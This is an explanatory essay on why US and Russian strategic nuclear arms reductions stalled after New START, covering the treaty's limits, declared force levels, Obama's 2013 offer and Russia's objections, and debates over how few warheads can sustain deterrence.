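# Why US and Russian strategic nuclear reductions stalled after New START

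## What did New START limit, and how far did the arsenals fall?

The New START treaty capped the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could each keep ready for use. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010. The US Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011, giving each side seven years to meet the limits. The two governments extended its ten-year term once, by the five years the text allowed. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps the two countries' strategic weapons, according to *The Aftermath* (2026) by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear forces.

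"Strategic" weapons are, roughly, those that can reach the other country's homeland. They include land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), long-range ballistic missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers.

### Deterrence and stability

Both countries justify these weapons as a deterrent. A state deters an attack by making the attacker expect retaliation that would outweigh anything the attack could gain. Because that threat depends on the weapons that would survive an attack, strategists care less about how many warheads a country owns than about its second-strike capability, or its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Countries usually maintain this capability by hiding submarines at sea. Russia also keeps some of its ICBMs on mobile launchers.

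Counterforce attacks target the other side's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. An effective enough counterforce strike would destroy the victim's second-strike capability, so each government worries about anything that could destroy its missiles on the ground or shoot them down in flight.

Strategic stability means that neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. It depends on the kind of weapon as well as the number. If a missile in a fixed silo carries ten warheads, an attacker might destroy all ten with one or two of its own, so the owner has a reason to fire early in a crisis. The START treaty of 1991, New START's forerunner, had a special sub-limit for the heaviest Soviet ICBMs, partly because American negotiators thought such missiles destabilising. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) notes that New START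 dropped the sub-limits, in part because the two governments by then worried less about Cold War models of stability.

### The three limits and how they counted

Article II of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* set three ceilings for each side, known as the central limits:

- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed together

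The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) explains that the 800 limit, unlike the 700 limit, kept either side from holding a large reserve of empty launchers that it could have filled to break out of the treaty quickly. Each country chose its own mix of forces within the three totals.

The treaty counted the strategic warheads actually on each deployed missile by counting its reentry vehicles, the cone-shaped shells that each protect one warhead on the way down. It counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber might carry 16 to 20 weapons. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors would have found none to count, and the negotiators settled on an arbitrary figure.

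A submarine missile with four warheads counted as four toward the 1,550 limit and one toward the 700 limit. A B-52 bomber counted as one toward each, however many nuclear weapons were stored at its base.

Each side declared its warhead totals every six months, and the other could check samples but never counted every warhead. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could arrive at a base at short notice, receive a list of how many warheads sat on each missile there, and pick one missile to check against the list. A side that understated its numbers risked having inspectors pick a missile that carried more warheads than listed.

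### What the treaty left out

New START did not limit or track warheads in storage, including those removed from missiles. This left both countries with a large upload capacity, meaning the number of stored warheads they could put back on existing missiles and bombers. Each of the 400 deployed American ICBMs carries one warhead, but about half could carry three. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarine force, and that Russia could add roughly 400 to its ICBMs and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Each country could also load hundreds of weapons onto bombers. Uploading would take days for bombers, months for submarines, and possibly years for a whole ICBM force.

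The treaty also excluded nonstrategic, or tactical, nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges. Russia has far more of these than the United States, and American officials were still objecting to the omission when the treaty expired. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, quotes the senior State Department arms control official calling the imbalance an "intolerable disadvantage".

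New START barely limited missile defences. It barred each side from putting interceptors in launchers for ICBMs or submarine-launched missiles, and from putting those missiles in interceptor launchers, but it exempted silos the United States had already converted. It also placed few limits on conventional forces. A long-range ballistic missile with a conventional warhead would have counted as if the warhead were nuclear, but bombers fully converted to conventional missions and submarines refitted to carry conventional cruise missiles did not count. The treaty bound only the United States and Russia, so it did not limit British, French or Chinese weapons.

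These gaps were deliberate. When Obama and Medvedev met in London in April 2009, they limited the talks to strategic offensive arms, which excluded missile defences, stored warheads and nonstrategic weapons before the negotiation began. The two governments returned to some of these issues in the treaty's nonbinding preamble. They recognised that offensive and defensive arms are connected, and that the connection "will become more important as strategic nuclear arms are reduced". They were also "mindful" of the effect of conventionally armed long-range missiles on strategic stability, and hoped to expand the "step-by-step process" of reductions, "including to a multilateral approach". Both governments had therefore acknowledged several likely obstacles to the next treaty before this one took effect.

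### Three falling ceilings

Before START, each side had more than 10,000 warheads on its strategic missiles and bombers. START limited each side to 6,000, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 lowered the limit to a range of 1,700 to 2,200, and New START, signed in 2010, lowered it to 1,550. The State Department's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* (2010) described the new limit as 74 percent below START's and 30 percent below the top of the Moscow Treaty's range.

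Those percentages somewhat overstate the treaty's cuts. The 30 percent figure is measured from the top of the Moscow Treaty's range, and would be 9 percent if measured from the bottom. The three treaties also counted warheads differently. START multiplied the number of launchers of each type by an assumed load. The Moscow Treaty had no counting rules, so the Americans included bomber weapons stored at bomber bases and the Russians left them out. New START counted every bomber as one warhead, which accounted for part of the American reduction on paper.

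### How far the forces fell

The declared numbers are a better guide. The table's 2011 figures are from the first data exchange, as Inside Defense reported it. The 2013 and 2014 figures are from the 2013 and January 2015 editions of the State Department fact sheet *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The deadline figures are from Kristensen's *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect* (2018), and the September 2022 figures are from TASS, the Russian state news agency.

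| Date of data | US warheads | Russian warheads | US missiles and bombers | Russian missiles and bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2011 (entry into force) | 1,800 | 1,537 | 882 | 521 |
| 1 March 2013 | 1,654 | 1,480 | 792 | 492 |
| 1 September 2014 | 1,642 | 1,643 | 794 | 528 |
| 5 February 2018 (deadline) | 1,350 | 1,444 | 652 | 527 |
| 1 September 2022 | 1,420 | 1,549 | 659 | 540 |
| 1 March 2023 | 1,419 | not provided | 662 | not provided |

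*Deployed strategic warheads, and deployed missiles and heavy bombers, as each side declared them under New START's counting rules.*

When New START took effect in 2011, Russia was already 13 warheads below the limit on deployed warheads and 179 below the limit on deployed missiles and bombers, though it had seven years to meet them. Kristensen, in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, wrote that this made one wonder what the delay over ratification had been about. By the 2018 deadline, the two countries had together removed 543 warheads from deployment. The United States removed 450 of them, a quarter of its deployed warheads, while Russia cut its deployed warheads by 6 percent.

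Russia then reversed even that. In its last declaration, in September 2022, it reported one warhead fewer than the ceiling and 12 more than it had started with. Inspectors had not checked that figure on site. The two sides had halted inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia refused to restart them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The End of New START*. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, so its column ends with the September 2022 declaration.

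The treaty did restrain Russia's forces, although the lasting cuts were American. The table misses a peak in Russia's deployed warheads. Kristensen (2017), in *New START Data*, reported that Russia had cut 235 deployed warheads in twelve months and was still 11 over the limit, which implies about 1,796 in the autumn of 2016. Some of that peak may have come from new missiles and submarines arriving before the old ones left. But Russia also took warheads off some of its missiles to comply, which it would hardly have needed to do if it was going to end up below 1,550 anyway. Critics who argued that Russia would probably shrink its forces with or without an agreement therefore look wrong, at least for the years just before the deadline.

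At the deadline, the United States had 125 more deployed missiles and bombers than Russia but fewer warheads spread across them, which left it more room to add warheads later. This advantage comes up often in Russian complaints.

### The arsenals in 2026

Because there are no more declarations, the figures below are outside estimates. They come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a page since updated for 2026, and from the same team's detailed surveys, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) and *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026).

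| Estimated warheads, early 2026 | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| On ICBMs | 400 | 892 |
| On submarine missiles | 970 | 704 |
| Stored at heavy bomber bases | 300 | 200 |
| Subtotal: strategic warheads deployed or at bomber bases | 1,670 | 1,796 |
| Military stockpile, including stored and nonstrategic warheads | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| Total, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement | 5,042 | 5,420 |

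Both subtotals are above 1,550, but this alone does not mean that either country broke the limit. The estimates include every weapon at bomber bases, whereas each bomber counted as one warhead under the treaty. This difference explains the American excess but not fully the Russian one, since the two missile rows alone add up to 1,596. The margin of error is probably larger than that 46-warhead gap, and Kristensen and colleagues still judge that Russia appears to be within the limits. The US government was less sure even before the treaty ended. The State Department (2025) reported that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024, though it ruled out, with high confidence, any large-scale breach.

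New START capped well under half of the warheads in either country's military stockpile. Russia's stockpile of 4,400 includes about 1,794 nonstrategic warheads, compared with roughly 100 American bombs deployed in Europe. The Russian total is uncertain. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, put it at about 4,600 in March 2026, but Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, think 4,400 is more accurate.

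### Ratchet and floor

The Moscow Treaty set a lower ceiling than START, and New START set a lower one still in 2010. The 2021 extension kept the same three limits, and neither the United States nor Russia has accepted a lower one since. When the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis observes in his article *The 700 Club* (2026) that this dialogue was the only new thing in their statement.

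One possible explanation is that the two countries had reached a level below which at least one of them would not go because of something New START did not limit, such as missile defences, conventional missiles or a neighbour's nuclear arsenal. For example, a government might accept 1,550 warheads while the other side's missile defences are small, but refuse 1,000 for fear that those defences will expand.

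The limit of 1,550 warheads was not an obvious stopping point. The United States met the 2018 deadline with 200 warheads to spare, and Russia with 106. Each had thousands more in storage or awaiting dismantlement. If a specific dispute outside the treaty, such as missile defence or third countries, was blocking further cuts, then resolving it should have let them continue. Alternatively, those objections may have been mostly talk, and one or both governments may have stopped wanting a smaller arsenal, or any agreement with the other. In that case, a deal on missile defence would have done very little to bring about further cuts.

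## What did the United States propose in 2013, and how did Russia answer?

In June 2013, little more than two years after New START took effect, Obama offered to cut deployed strategic warheads by up to a third if Russia did the same. Russian officials neither accepted the offer nor made a counteroffer. They listed other weapons and other countries that any further agreement would have to take into account. Analysts have since cited several of these to explain why reductions ended.

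### The study behind the offer

The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, set a goal of reducing the number and role of American nuclear weapons. The next year, Obama asked the Pentagon to lead a follow-up study of what deterrence required and how large a force that implied. Officials planned to finish the study in 90 days but took about two years, according to Reif's *President Obama’s Berlin Speech and New Nuclear Weapons Policy Guidance* (2013).

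The study led to new employment guidance, the president's instructions to the armed forces about what nuclear weapons are for and which missions to plan. The White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Strategy of the United States* (2013) summarizes it publicly. Obama told the Pentagon to plan only for the missions that deterrence needed, and to rely more on conventional weapons to deter non-nuclear attacks. He also wanted less planning for launch under attack, in which a country fires its missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them, because he considered a surprise disarming strike "exceedingly remote". Fewer missions require fewer warheads, and Obama concluded that the United States could safely go up to a third below New START's limit, though the summary contains no calculation to support that fraction.

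The guidance kept much of the existing nuclear policy. Reif noted that the Pentagon's longer report to Congress retained all three kinds of strategic forces (ICBMs, submarines and bombers), the ability to base nuclear bombs in Europe, and "significant counterforce capabilities". The Arms Control Association's *Falling Short of Prague* described the guidance as a relatively small adjustment that left decades-old principles of nuclear planning in place.

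Keeping counterforce probably limited how low the number could go, since it gives a military many more targets than retaliation against cities would. According to one report Reif cited, officials considered a smaller "deterrence-only" force but decided it was not feasible for the time being.

### The offer in Berlin

Obama announced the result at the Brandenburg Gate on 19 June 2013. He said that the United States could maintain its deterrent "while reducing our deployed strategic nuclear weapons by up to one-third", and that he intended "to seek negotiated cuts with Russia" (The White House, *President Obama Speaks to the People of Berlin*, 2013). A one-third cut from 1,550 would leave about 1,033 warheads. Most news reports rounded this to 1,000, while Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat then at the Brookings Institution, put it at 1,000 or 1,100.

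Obama separately promised to work with NATO allies towards "bold reductions" in American and Russian tactical weapons in Europe. He gave no number and did not explain how the two sets of cuts would fit together. Pifer recalled in *U.S.-Russian Arms Control in the Absence of a Summit* (Brookings, 2013) that in 2011 American officials had been interested in one limit on all nuclear weapons, with a sub-limit for deployed strategic warheads. They had since become less interested, partly because they doubted they could finish such an agreement before Obama left office in January 2017.

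The nonstrategic half of the offer was barely a proposal. The Pentagon's study had not covered the American bombs in Europe, and NATO governments were still discussing which confidence-building measures might persuade Russia to negotiate. According to Russia Beyond the Headlines' *American idealist in Europe*, Russia's long-standing condition was that the United States first withdraw its nonstrategic weapons from Europe. Russian officials mostly ignored this part of the speech.

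The strategic half of the proposal would have required Russia to remove warheads, which New START at first had not. To get from their declared totals of March 2013 to 1,033, the United States would have had to remove 621 warheads and Russia 447, or three in every ten of its total. Russia was also bringing in new missiles that carried several warheads each, and its declared total rose over the following year. Obama was therefore asking Russia to give up warheads it had shown no sign of wanting to lose, in exchange for American warheads that his government had just decided it could do without.

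Obama could have made the American cuts without Russia's agreement, but he chose to bargain. *Russia Could Stand in Way of Obama's Nuclear Cuts* (The Moscow Times, 2013) pointed out that this made the plan depend on a government "in no mood to agree". He left open a nonbinding deal in which both sides would cut in step, which would have avoided a vote in a hostile Senate.

### What the Russians said

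Obama told Putin about the offer on 17 June, two days before the speech, when they met at the G8 summit in Northern Ireland. AFP's *Obama understands Russia's concerns over nuclear cuts* (2013) reported Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov's later television account of the exchange. Lavrov said that Putin answered that the two countries had to consider every factor that influences strategic stability, "without exception", and that Obama said he understood. Almost any weapon that might affect a nuclear war could count as such a factor, and Russian officials named many over the following days.

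| Official | Date (2013) | Missile defence | Precision conventional weapons | Other nuclear states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Putin, president | 19 June | yes | yes | – |
| Dmitry Rogozin, deputy prime minister | 19 June | yes | – | – |
| Yuri Ushakov, Kremlin foreign policy aide | 19 June | – | – | yes |
| Sergei Ryabkov, deputy foreign minister | 19–20 June | yes | yes | yes |
| Sergei Lavrov, foreign minister | 20–22 June | yes | yes | yes |
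| Sergei Ryabkov | 7 August | yes | yes | – |

*Objections that Russian officials raised to further cuts, in the statements described below.*

Rogozin, who oversaw the defence industry, asked how Russia could take the offer seriously while the United States was building up its ability to intercept Russian missiles. He told reporters, in remarks carried by The Hindu, that anyone who ignored the link between offence and defence was either incompetent or engaging in "blunt lying, bluffing and deception". Ryabkov, in milder terms, ruled out any discussion of cuts until the two sides had found an "acceptable solution" on missile defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama seeks further cuts to U.S., Russia nuclear arsenals*.

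That day, Putin told a meeting on Russia's air and missile defences that the country could not allow anyone to upset the system of strategic deterrence or make its nuclear forces less effective. He named American missile defence and precision weapons as the dangers, but did not mention Obama's offer in public. TASS reported that the government planned to spend about 3.4 trillion roubles on Russia's air and missile defences, a fifth of its budget for rearming the army and navy.

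**Precision conventional weapons.** Lavrov gave the fullest explanation of Russia's objection to these weapons in an interview on 21 June (Isachenkov 2013, *Russia*, Associated Press). He worried about "prompt global strike", an American project to develop conventional weapons that could hit a target anywhere in the world within about an hour. Lavrov said such a weapon would lack the inhumane effects of a nuclear one, "but militarily it's much more efficient". He did not say what limits Russia wanted. In August Ryabkov complained more narrowly about non-nuclear warheads on strategic missiles and bombers, although New START already counted those on missiles.

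**Other nuclear states.** Ushakov said that Russian diplomats had told Washington before the speech that other nuclear powers would have to take part in further cuts. AFP's *Moscow gives Obama's nuclear cuts proposal cool reception* (2013) quotes him as saying that the world had changed since the 1960s and 1970s, when only Washington and Moscow held such talks. Lavrov's reason was that another round would bring the two arsenals down to levels comparable with those of other countries. On 22 June he called for every country with nuclear weapons to take part, not only the "official" nuclear powers, the news site PanARMENIAN.Net reported in *Lavrov* (2013). That would have brought in Britain, France and China, and also India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has such weapons.

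Ryabkov and Lavrov also mentioned weapons in space, and Lavrov added NATO's advantage in conventional forces.

### Conditions or excuses?

Ryabkov said that several ministries would analyse the offer and that this would take some time, according to Interfax's *Russia to take time to thoroughly analyze Obama's arms cuts proposal* (2013). Lavrov said that experts from the two countries would meet. Within a week, however, analysts at OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, concluded that Russia did not want a smaller arsenal. OSW's *Russia and President Obama’s disarmament initiative* (2013) argued that Moscow valued parity with the United States and did not want to fall towards the level of Britain, France and especially China. It also argued that Moscow saw the talks mainly as a way to win concessions on missile defence from a president who cared a great deal about disarmament.

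Missile defence looks the most like a real condition, because it was the only one of the three on which the Russians said what would satisfy them. They wanted a legal guarantee that American defences would not target Russian missiles. In April 2013 the Americans had proposed instead that each side tell the other how many interceptors and other key components it planned to have, so that either could see a threat coming. Ryabkov called this a step in the right direction, but "absolutely insufficient" as the basis for a compromise, in Interfax's *No progress in nuke arms reduction unless Russia, US agree on ABM* (2013). The Russians made no definite demand on precision weapons. On other nuclear states, they asked for a negotiation that neither Washington nor Moscow could have convened by itself, and Lavrov made it harder within a few days by widening the list. These two conditions may have been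 sincere, but Washington could not have met them as the Russians stated them that summer.

### Pifer's case for accepting

In *Moscow Should Stop Stonewalling on Arms Cuts*, published by Brookings on 2 July 2013, Pifer argued that Russia should have taken the deal and that its objections were premature. The United States would have at most 44 interceptors able to hit a strategic warhead in 2017, against the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed Russia. France had about 300 nuclear weapons in total, and China and Britain about 250 each, so the United States and Russia would still be far ahead with 1,000 deployed warheads each and thousands more in storage. Pifer wrote that a legal guarantee on missile defence and talks among all the nuclear powers might both make sense one day, but that Washington and Moscow could take at least one more step by themselves first. Meanwhile, they could try to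 persuade Britain, France and China not to enlarge their arsenals as long as the United States and Russia kept reducing theirs.

He also thought the cuts would be good for Russia, which would save money, face a smaller American arsenal and be in a better position to urge restraint on others. Even 1,000 warheads would be more than enough, since he found it hard to imagine a war in which either side could reasonably use more than tens of them. If Russia stayed above 1,000, it would give the United States its main reason to do the same.

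The numbers in 2013 supported Pifer and contradicted Lavrov's claim that one more round of cuts would bring the two countries level with the other nuclear powers. But Russian officials also worried about what the United States might build later, since the number of interceptors can grow over the life of a treaty. Pifer argued that the exchange of plans Washington had proposed in April would give Russia enough warning to react. That is reasonable if Russia trusts the plans, but Ryabkov complained that the American proposals contained nothing to make such assurances believable. Pifer's case also assumes that the Kremlin would have seen a smaller arsenal as a gain. If OSW was right about the value Moscow placed on standing well above China, Britain and France, the savings may not have been much of an inducement.

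### The cancelled summit

Obama and Putin were due to meet in Moscow in early September. American officials told Pifer that they hoped to reach a settlement on missile defence and agree on principles for negotiating further nuclear cuts. They met their Russian counterparts in June and July to prepare, but by July they were hinting that the summit was in doubt.

On 7 August the White House called off the president's trip to Russia, formally postponing it. In its *Statement by the Press Secretary on the President’s Travel to Russia*, the administration cited a lack of progress over the previous twelve months on missile defence and arms control, trade, global security issues, and human rights. It added that Russia's "disappointing decision" to grant temporary asylum to Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor who had leaked documents about American surveillance, "was also a factor".

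The White House had an interest in making the cancellation look like more than anger about Snowden, so the order in which it listed its reasons is somewhat suspect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Obama cancels visit with Putin. Why?* quoted Ben Rhodes, the deputy national security adviser, who said Russia's decision to grant Snowden asylum had worsened a relationship already in trouble. Pifer found it a bit odd that the White House cancelled two days before the two countries' foreign and defence ministers were to meet in Washington, instead of waiting to see what the ministers brought.

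On arms control, though, the Russian side supported the American account. In an interview published on the day of the cancellation, Ryabkov told Interfax that there were very few real prospects for further nuclear reductions, "if not to say they do not exist at all". The ministers met as planned on 9 August, and the Russians brought nothing new on missile defence. The Snowden affair may have led to the cancellation of Obama and Putin's meeting, but the two sides were not close to a nuclear agreement.

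Russian officials kept the same position for the rest of the year. Asked about the Berlin proposals in November, the diplomat Alexei Meshkov told DW's *Mid-East in focus* (2013) that there were other nuclear powers to consider, and many weapons comparable to nuclear ones. In December, according to Interfax (2013), Putin warned the Russian parliament that precision weapons and missile defences together could "bring to naught all earlier agreements" on strategic nuclear arms. Russia did not annex Crimea until the following March, so the conflict over Ukraine cannot explain why the Berlin offer had made no progress by then.

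## How few warheads can two rivals hold and still deter each other?

Russian officials answered Obama's 2013 offer by pointing to weapons and countries that a deal between Moscow and Washington would not cover. Even without those, the two countries might need a minimum number of warheads to deter each other. With fewer warheads on each side, an attacker has fewer targets to destroy, and any warheads it has concealed or stored matter more. A country that has lost most of a small force may also have too few warheads left to threaten anything except cities. Most of these arguments apply to arsenals of a few hundred warheads or fewer, well below the 1,000 or so that Obama proposed.

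### What a first strike leaves behind

In the late 1950s Albert Wohlstetter criticised American planners for trying to match Soviet weapons. He argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence depended on second-strike capability, because even a large number of bombs might fail to deter an enemy that could destroy them first.

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out what this implies for arms limits in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). He supposed that a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack if it is to retaliate adequately, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. Against 400 missiles it must fire more than 800, and against 800 it must fire more than 2,400.

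If both sides have 800 missiles, neither can come close to disarming the other. With 200 each, either side can almost disarm the other by firing everything. A treaty that cut both sides from 800 to 200 would treat them equally and still make a first strike more tempting. Schelling concluded that fewer weapons are not always safer. In a 1960 essay, reprinted as *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), he wrote that it could be an open question whether rivals should negotiate for more arms, fewer arms or different ones.

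### A simple exchange model

Schelling's attacker knows where every missile is. The formula below, a simple version of what analysts call an exchange model, allows for weapons that the attacker cannot find:

Survivors = N × [a + (1 − a)(1 − k)^m]

N is the number of warheads the defender has before the attack, and a is the share that the attacker cannot find, such as those on submarines at sea. The attacker sends m warheads at each target it can find. Each warhead destroys its target with probability k, so a target survives with probability (1 − k)^m.

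Suppose 30 percent of a force is hidden (a = 0.3), each attacking warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target (k = 0.8), and the attacker aims two warheads at each target it can find (m = 2). Each of those targets then has a 4 percent chance of surviving (0.2 × 0.2). A force of 1,000 warheads keeps the 300 that are hidden and 4 percent of the other 700, for a total of 328. A force of 1,550 keeps about 508, and a force of 300 keeps about 98.

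These inputs are illustrative but plausible. The political scientist Daryl Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), estimated that two American warheads have about a 96 percent chance of destroying a Russian missile silo, which matches k = 0.8. For a, the United States would be hiding about 29 percent of its strategic warheads in 2026 if half of those on its submarines were at sea and an attacker could find all its other warheads.

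The hidden share makes a very large difference:

| Share the attacker cannot find (a) | Survivors of 1,550 | Survivors of 1,000 | Survivors of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 40 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 211 | 136 | 41 |
| 0.3 | 508 | 328 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 806 | 520 | 156 |
| 0.7 | 1,104 | 712 | 214 |

*Average number of surviving warheads, with k = 0.8 and m = 2. Illustrative.*

A force of 300 warheads with 70 percent hidden would have slightly more left after a first strike than a force of 1,550 with 10 percent hidden. A country that cut its force from 1,550 to 1,000 warheads while raising the hidden share from 30 to 50 percent would have 520 survivors instead of 508.

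The surviving fraction is the same for every N, so a country that cuts its warheads by a third also loses a third of its surviving warheads, and there is no level at which the force suddenly becomes vulnerable. There is a minimum only if something else stays fixed while the totals fall. That might be the number of warheads a government thinks it needs for retaliation, as in Schelling's example, or the number of threatening weapons that the agreement does not limit.

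The formula favors the attacker in one respect, because it assumes the attacker has all the warheads it needs. If each warhead the attacker could find in a force of 1,550 were a separate target, hitting them all twice would take 2,170 warheads, far more than New START allowed. In practice, many warheads sit together on one missile or on one submarine in port, so an attacker could destroy them with fewer shots. This clustering also makes the averages less reliable, since an attacker that happened to find one submarine at sea would eliminate dozens of warheads at once. The formula also ignores attacks on the leaders who would order the retaliation and the communications links that would carry their orders.

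### Hidden and uploaded warheads

A treaty can lower declared totals without lowering the number of warheads one side might conceal or bring out of storage. Suppose two countries have equal forces, every warhead is a separate target, and 30 percent of the warheads are hidden. One country attacks with all its warheads, and k is still 0.8.

| Warheads on each side | Survivors if the attacker has no extra warheads | Survivors if the attacker has 200 extra |
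|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 608 | 576 |
| 1,000 | 392 | 360 |
| 300 | 118 | 96 |

*Illustrative. Five of the six figures are higher than the previous table's figures for 30 percent hidden, because the attacker runs out of warheads before it can hit every target it can find twice. The exception is the 96, where the attacker has enough to hit some targets three times.*

The 200 extra warheads reduce the number of surviving warheads by 5 percent when each side has 1,550, by 8 percent at 1,000, and by almost a fifth at 300. Cheating on that scale would therefore have made little difference at the level Obama proposed.

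Upload capacity is a bigger problem because it is legal and, on both sides, far larger than 200 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' estimates imply that the United States could add some 800 to 900 warheads to its ICBMs and submarines. That would increase a force of 1,550 by a little over half, but nearly double a force of 1,000. A government that reached 1,000 by moving 550 warheads from its missiles into storage would also increase its upload capacity by up to 550. A one-third cut would therefore have made stored warheads more important, though uploading is slow enough that the other side would have time to do the same.

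The problem is worst when the limit is zero. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), Schelling wrote that he could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. He expected each former nuclear power to assume in any serious crisis that the others were rebuilding their weapons. The first to finish a few could use them to destroy its rivals' facilities or to demand surrender, so every government would have plans to rebuild first.

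Schelling was objecting to eliminating nuclear weapons entirely, though opponents of disarmament could easily quote this essay against any cut. He wrote that drastic reductions made sense and that large American and Russian cuts should make nuclear relations calmer. But he worried about how governments might carry them out. Some proposals would have kept warheads apart from their missiles to slow down any launch. An attacker could then disable a weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the road between them, and a country that stored its warheads in clusters would be undoing decades of work on dispersing them.

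### The case for a few hundred

Supporters of minimum deterrence think a small, survivable force is enough to prevent a nuclear attack, and that anything beyond it adds very little. The best-known number came from two professors at US Air Force colleges and a serving Air Force colonel. Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub, in *Remembrance of Things Past* (2016), an article first published in 2010, proposed a force of 311 weapons:

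- 100 ICBMs with one warhead each
- 192 submarine missiles with one warhead each
- 19 B-2 bombers, counted as one weapon each

They argued that the damage even a few nuclear weapons can do makes leaders cautious. They asked why the United States needed thousands of weapons if China could deter it with a much smaller force. They also thought it did not matter whether Russia made the same cuts, since Russian cities would remain at risk either way.

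A follow-up, *Minimum Deterrence and its Critics* (2010), quoted McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who thought that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". It also considered a surprise attack that destroyed half of the 311 weapons, which would leave more than 150. In *The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals* (2012), Forsyth applied the same reasoning to an arsenal of 100, which would leave 50.

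The assumption that half the force would be lost may be too optimistic. The follow-up article's force had eight submarines, with four in port at any time. On the exchange model's inputs, the 96 missiles at sea and about nine of the other 215 weapons would survive, or 105 of the 311. The original article's force had twelve submarines, with eight on patrol, which would hide at least 128 missiles. No country could dismiss retaliation on either scale, so the argument still holds, but it depends more on the number of submarines at sea than on the total of 311.

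A commission set up by Global Zero, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, arrived at a higher number in 2012. Its members included General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior post in the American military. The commission proposed keeping 900 warheads, 720 for ten submarines and 180 for 18 bombers, and scrapping all ICBMs and tactical weapons. The Arms Control Association reported that half of the 900 would be deployed, though not ready for immediate launch, and half would be in storage. That would leave about 450 deployed warheads, less than half of what Obama offered a year later.

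Cartwright told a Senate hearing that the ability to retaliate with 300 nuclear weapons was "catastrophic", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Gen. Cartwright* (2012). He also acknowledged that the plan would end America's ability to strike first. Unlike Forsyth and colleagues, he thought the United States would have to adopt it jointly with Russia, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New US Nuclear Posture Proposed* reported.

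Eliminating ICBMs would raise the hidden share of the deployed force, since an attacker always knows where the silos are. But Schelling's objection about clusters applies to the stored half of the arsenal. An attacker could destroy that half by striking the storage sites, without finding any submarines.

### The case against small arsenals

The National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, published the most thorough attack on minimum deterrence in 2013, the year of Obama's offer. The reviewers of *Minimum Deterrence*, by Payne and colleagues, included two people who had served as secretary of defence or director of central intelligence and several retired commanders of nuclear forces. Payne and colleagues mainly objected that nobody can predict how many warheads will deter a particular leader in a particular crisis. They argued that the United States needs a large and varied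 force to cover the possibilities, because leaders misjudge situations and value different things.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to know that 311 warheads are enough. Payne's later article, *Why US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter* (2016), cites an academic who guessed in 1961 that the prospect of losing about ten cities would deter the Soviet Union, while admitting that no one knew. But the same uncertainty applies to larger forces, including one of 1,550 warheads, and Payne and colleagues gave no method for finding a number at which the doubt becomes acceptable.

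They also objected that a nuclear force serves purposes besides deterring an attack on its owner. The United States promises to defend NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, and some allies might build their own weapons if they lost confidence in that promise. The United States might also need to deter more than one opponent at once, and if deterrence failed, it would want to destroy enemy weapons before they could do more damage. Forsyth and colleagues, who were less attached to the alliances, answered that France had built its own bomb despite American guarantees and that alliances can draw more countries into a war.

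Payne and colleagues argued that if the United States relied on a few submarines, its enemies would try harder to find them. BASIC, a think tank that studies disarmament, found this credible but was less impressed with the study as a whole. It complained that the study never settled what "minimum" meant, since it cited figures from 300 to 1,100.

### Cities or missiles?

The dispute over what to target bears most directly on whether 1,000 warheads are enough. A city is large and easy to destroy, so a few dozen warheads that survive an attack can threaten many cities. A missile silo or a buried command post may take two accurate warheads. A country with few surviving warheads is therefore under pressure to aim at cities. Payne and colleagues rejected doing so on legal and moral grounds, and because an enemy might not believe the threat. They noted that Democratic and Republican administrations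 had rejected it for decades.

In 1960, Schelling saw an advantage in threatening cities. Weapons that can hit cities but cannot destroy the other side's missiles give neither side a reason to strike first. Weapons accurate enough to spare civilians are also useful for a disarming attack.

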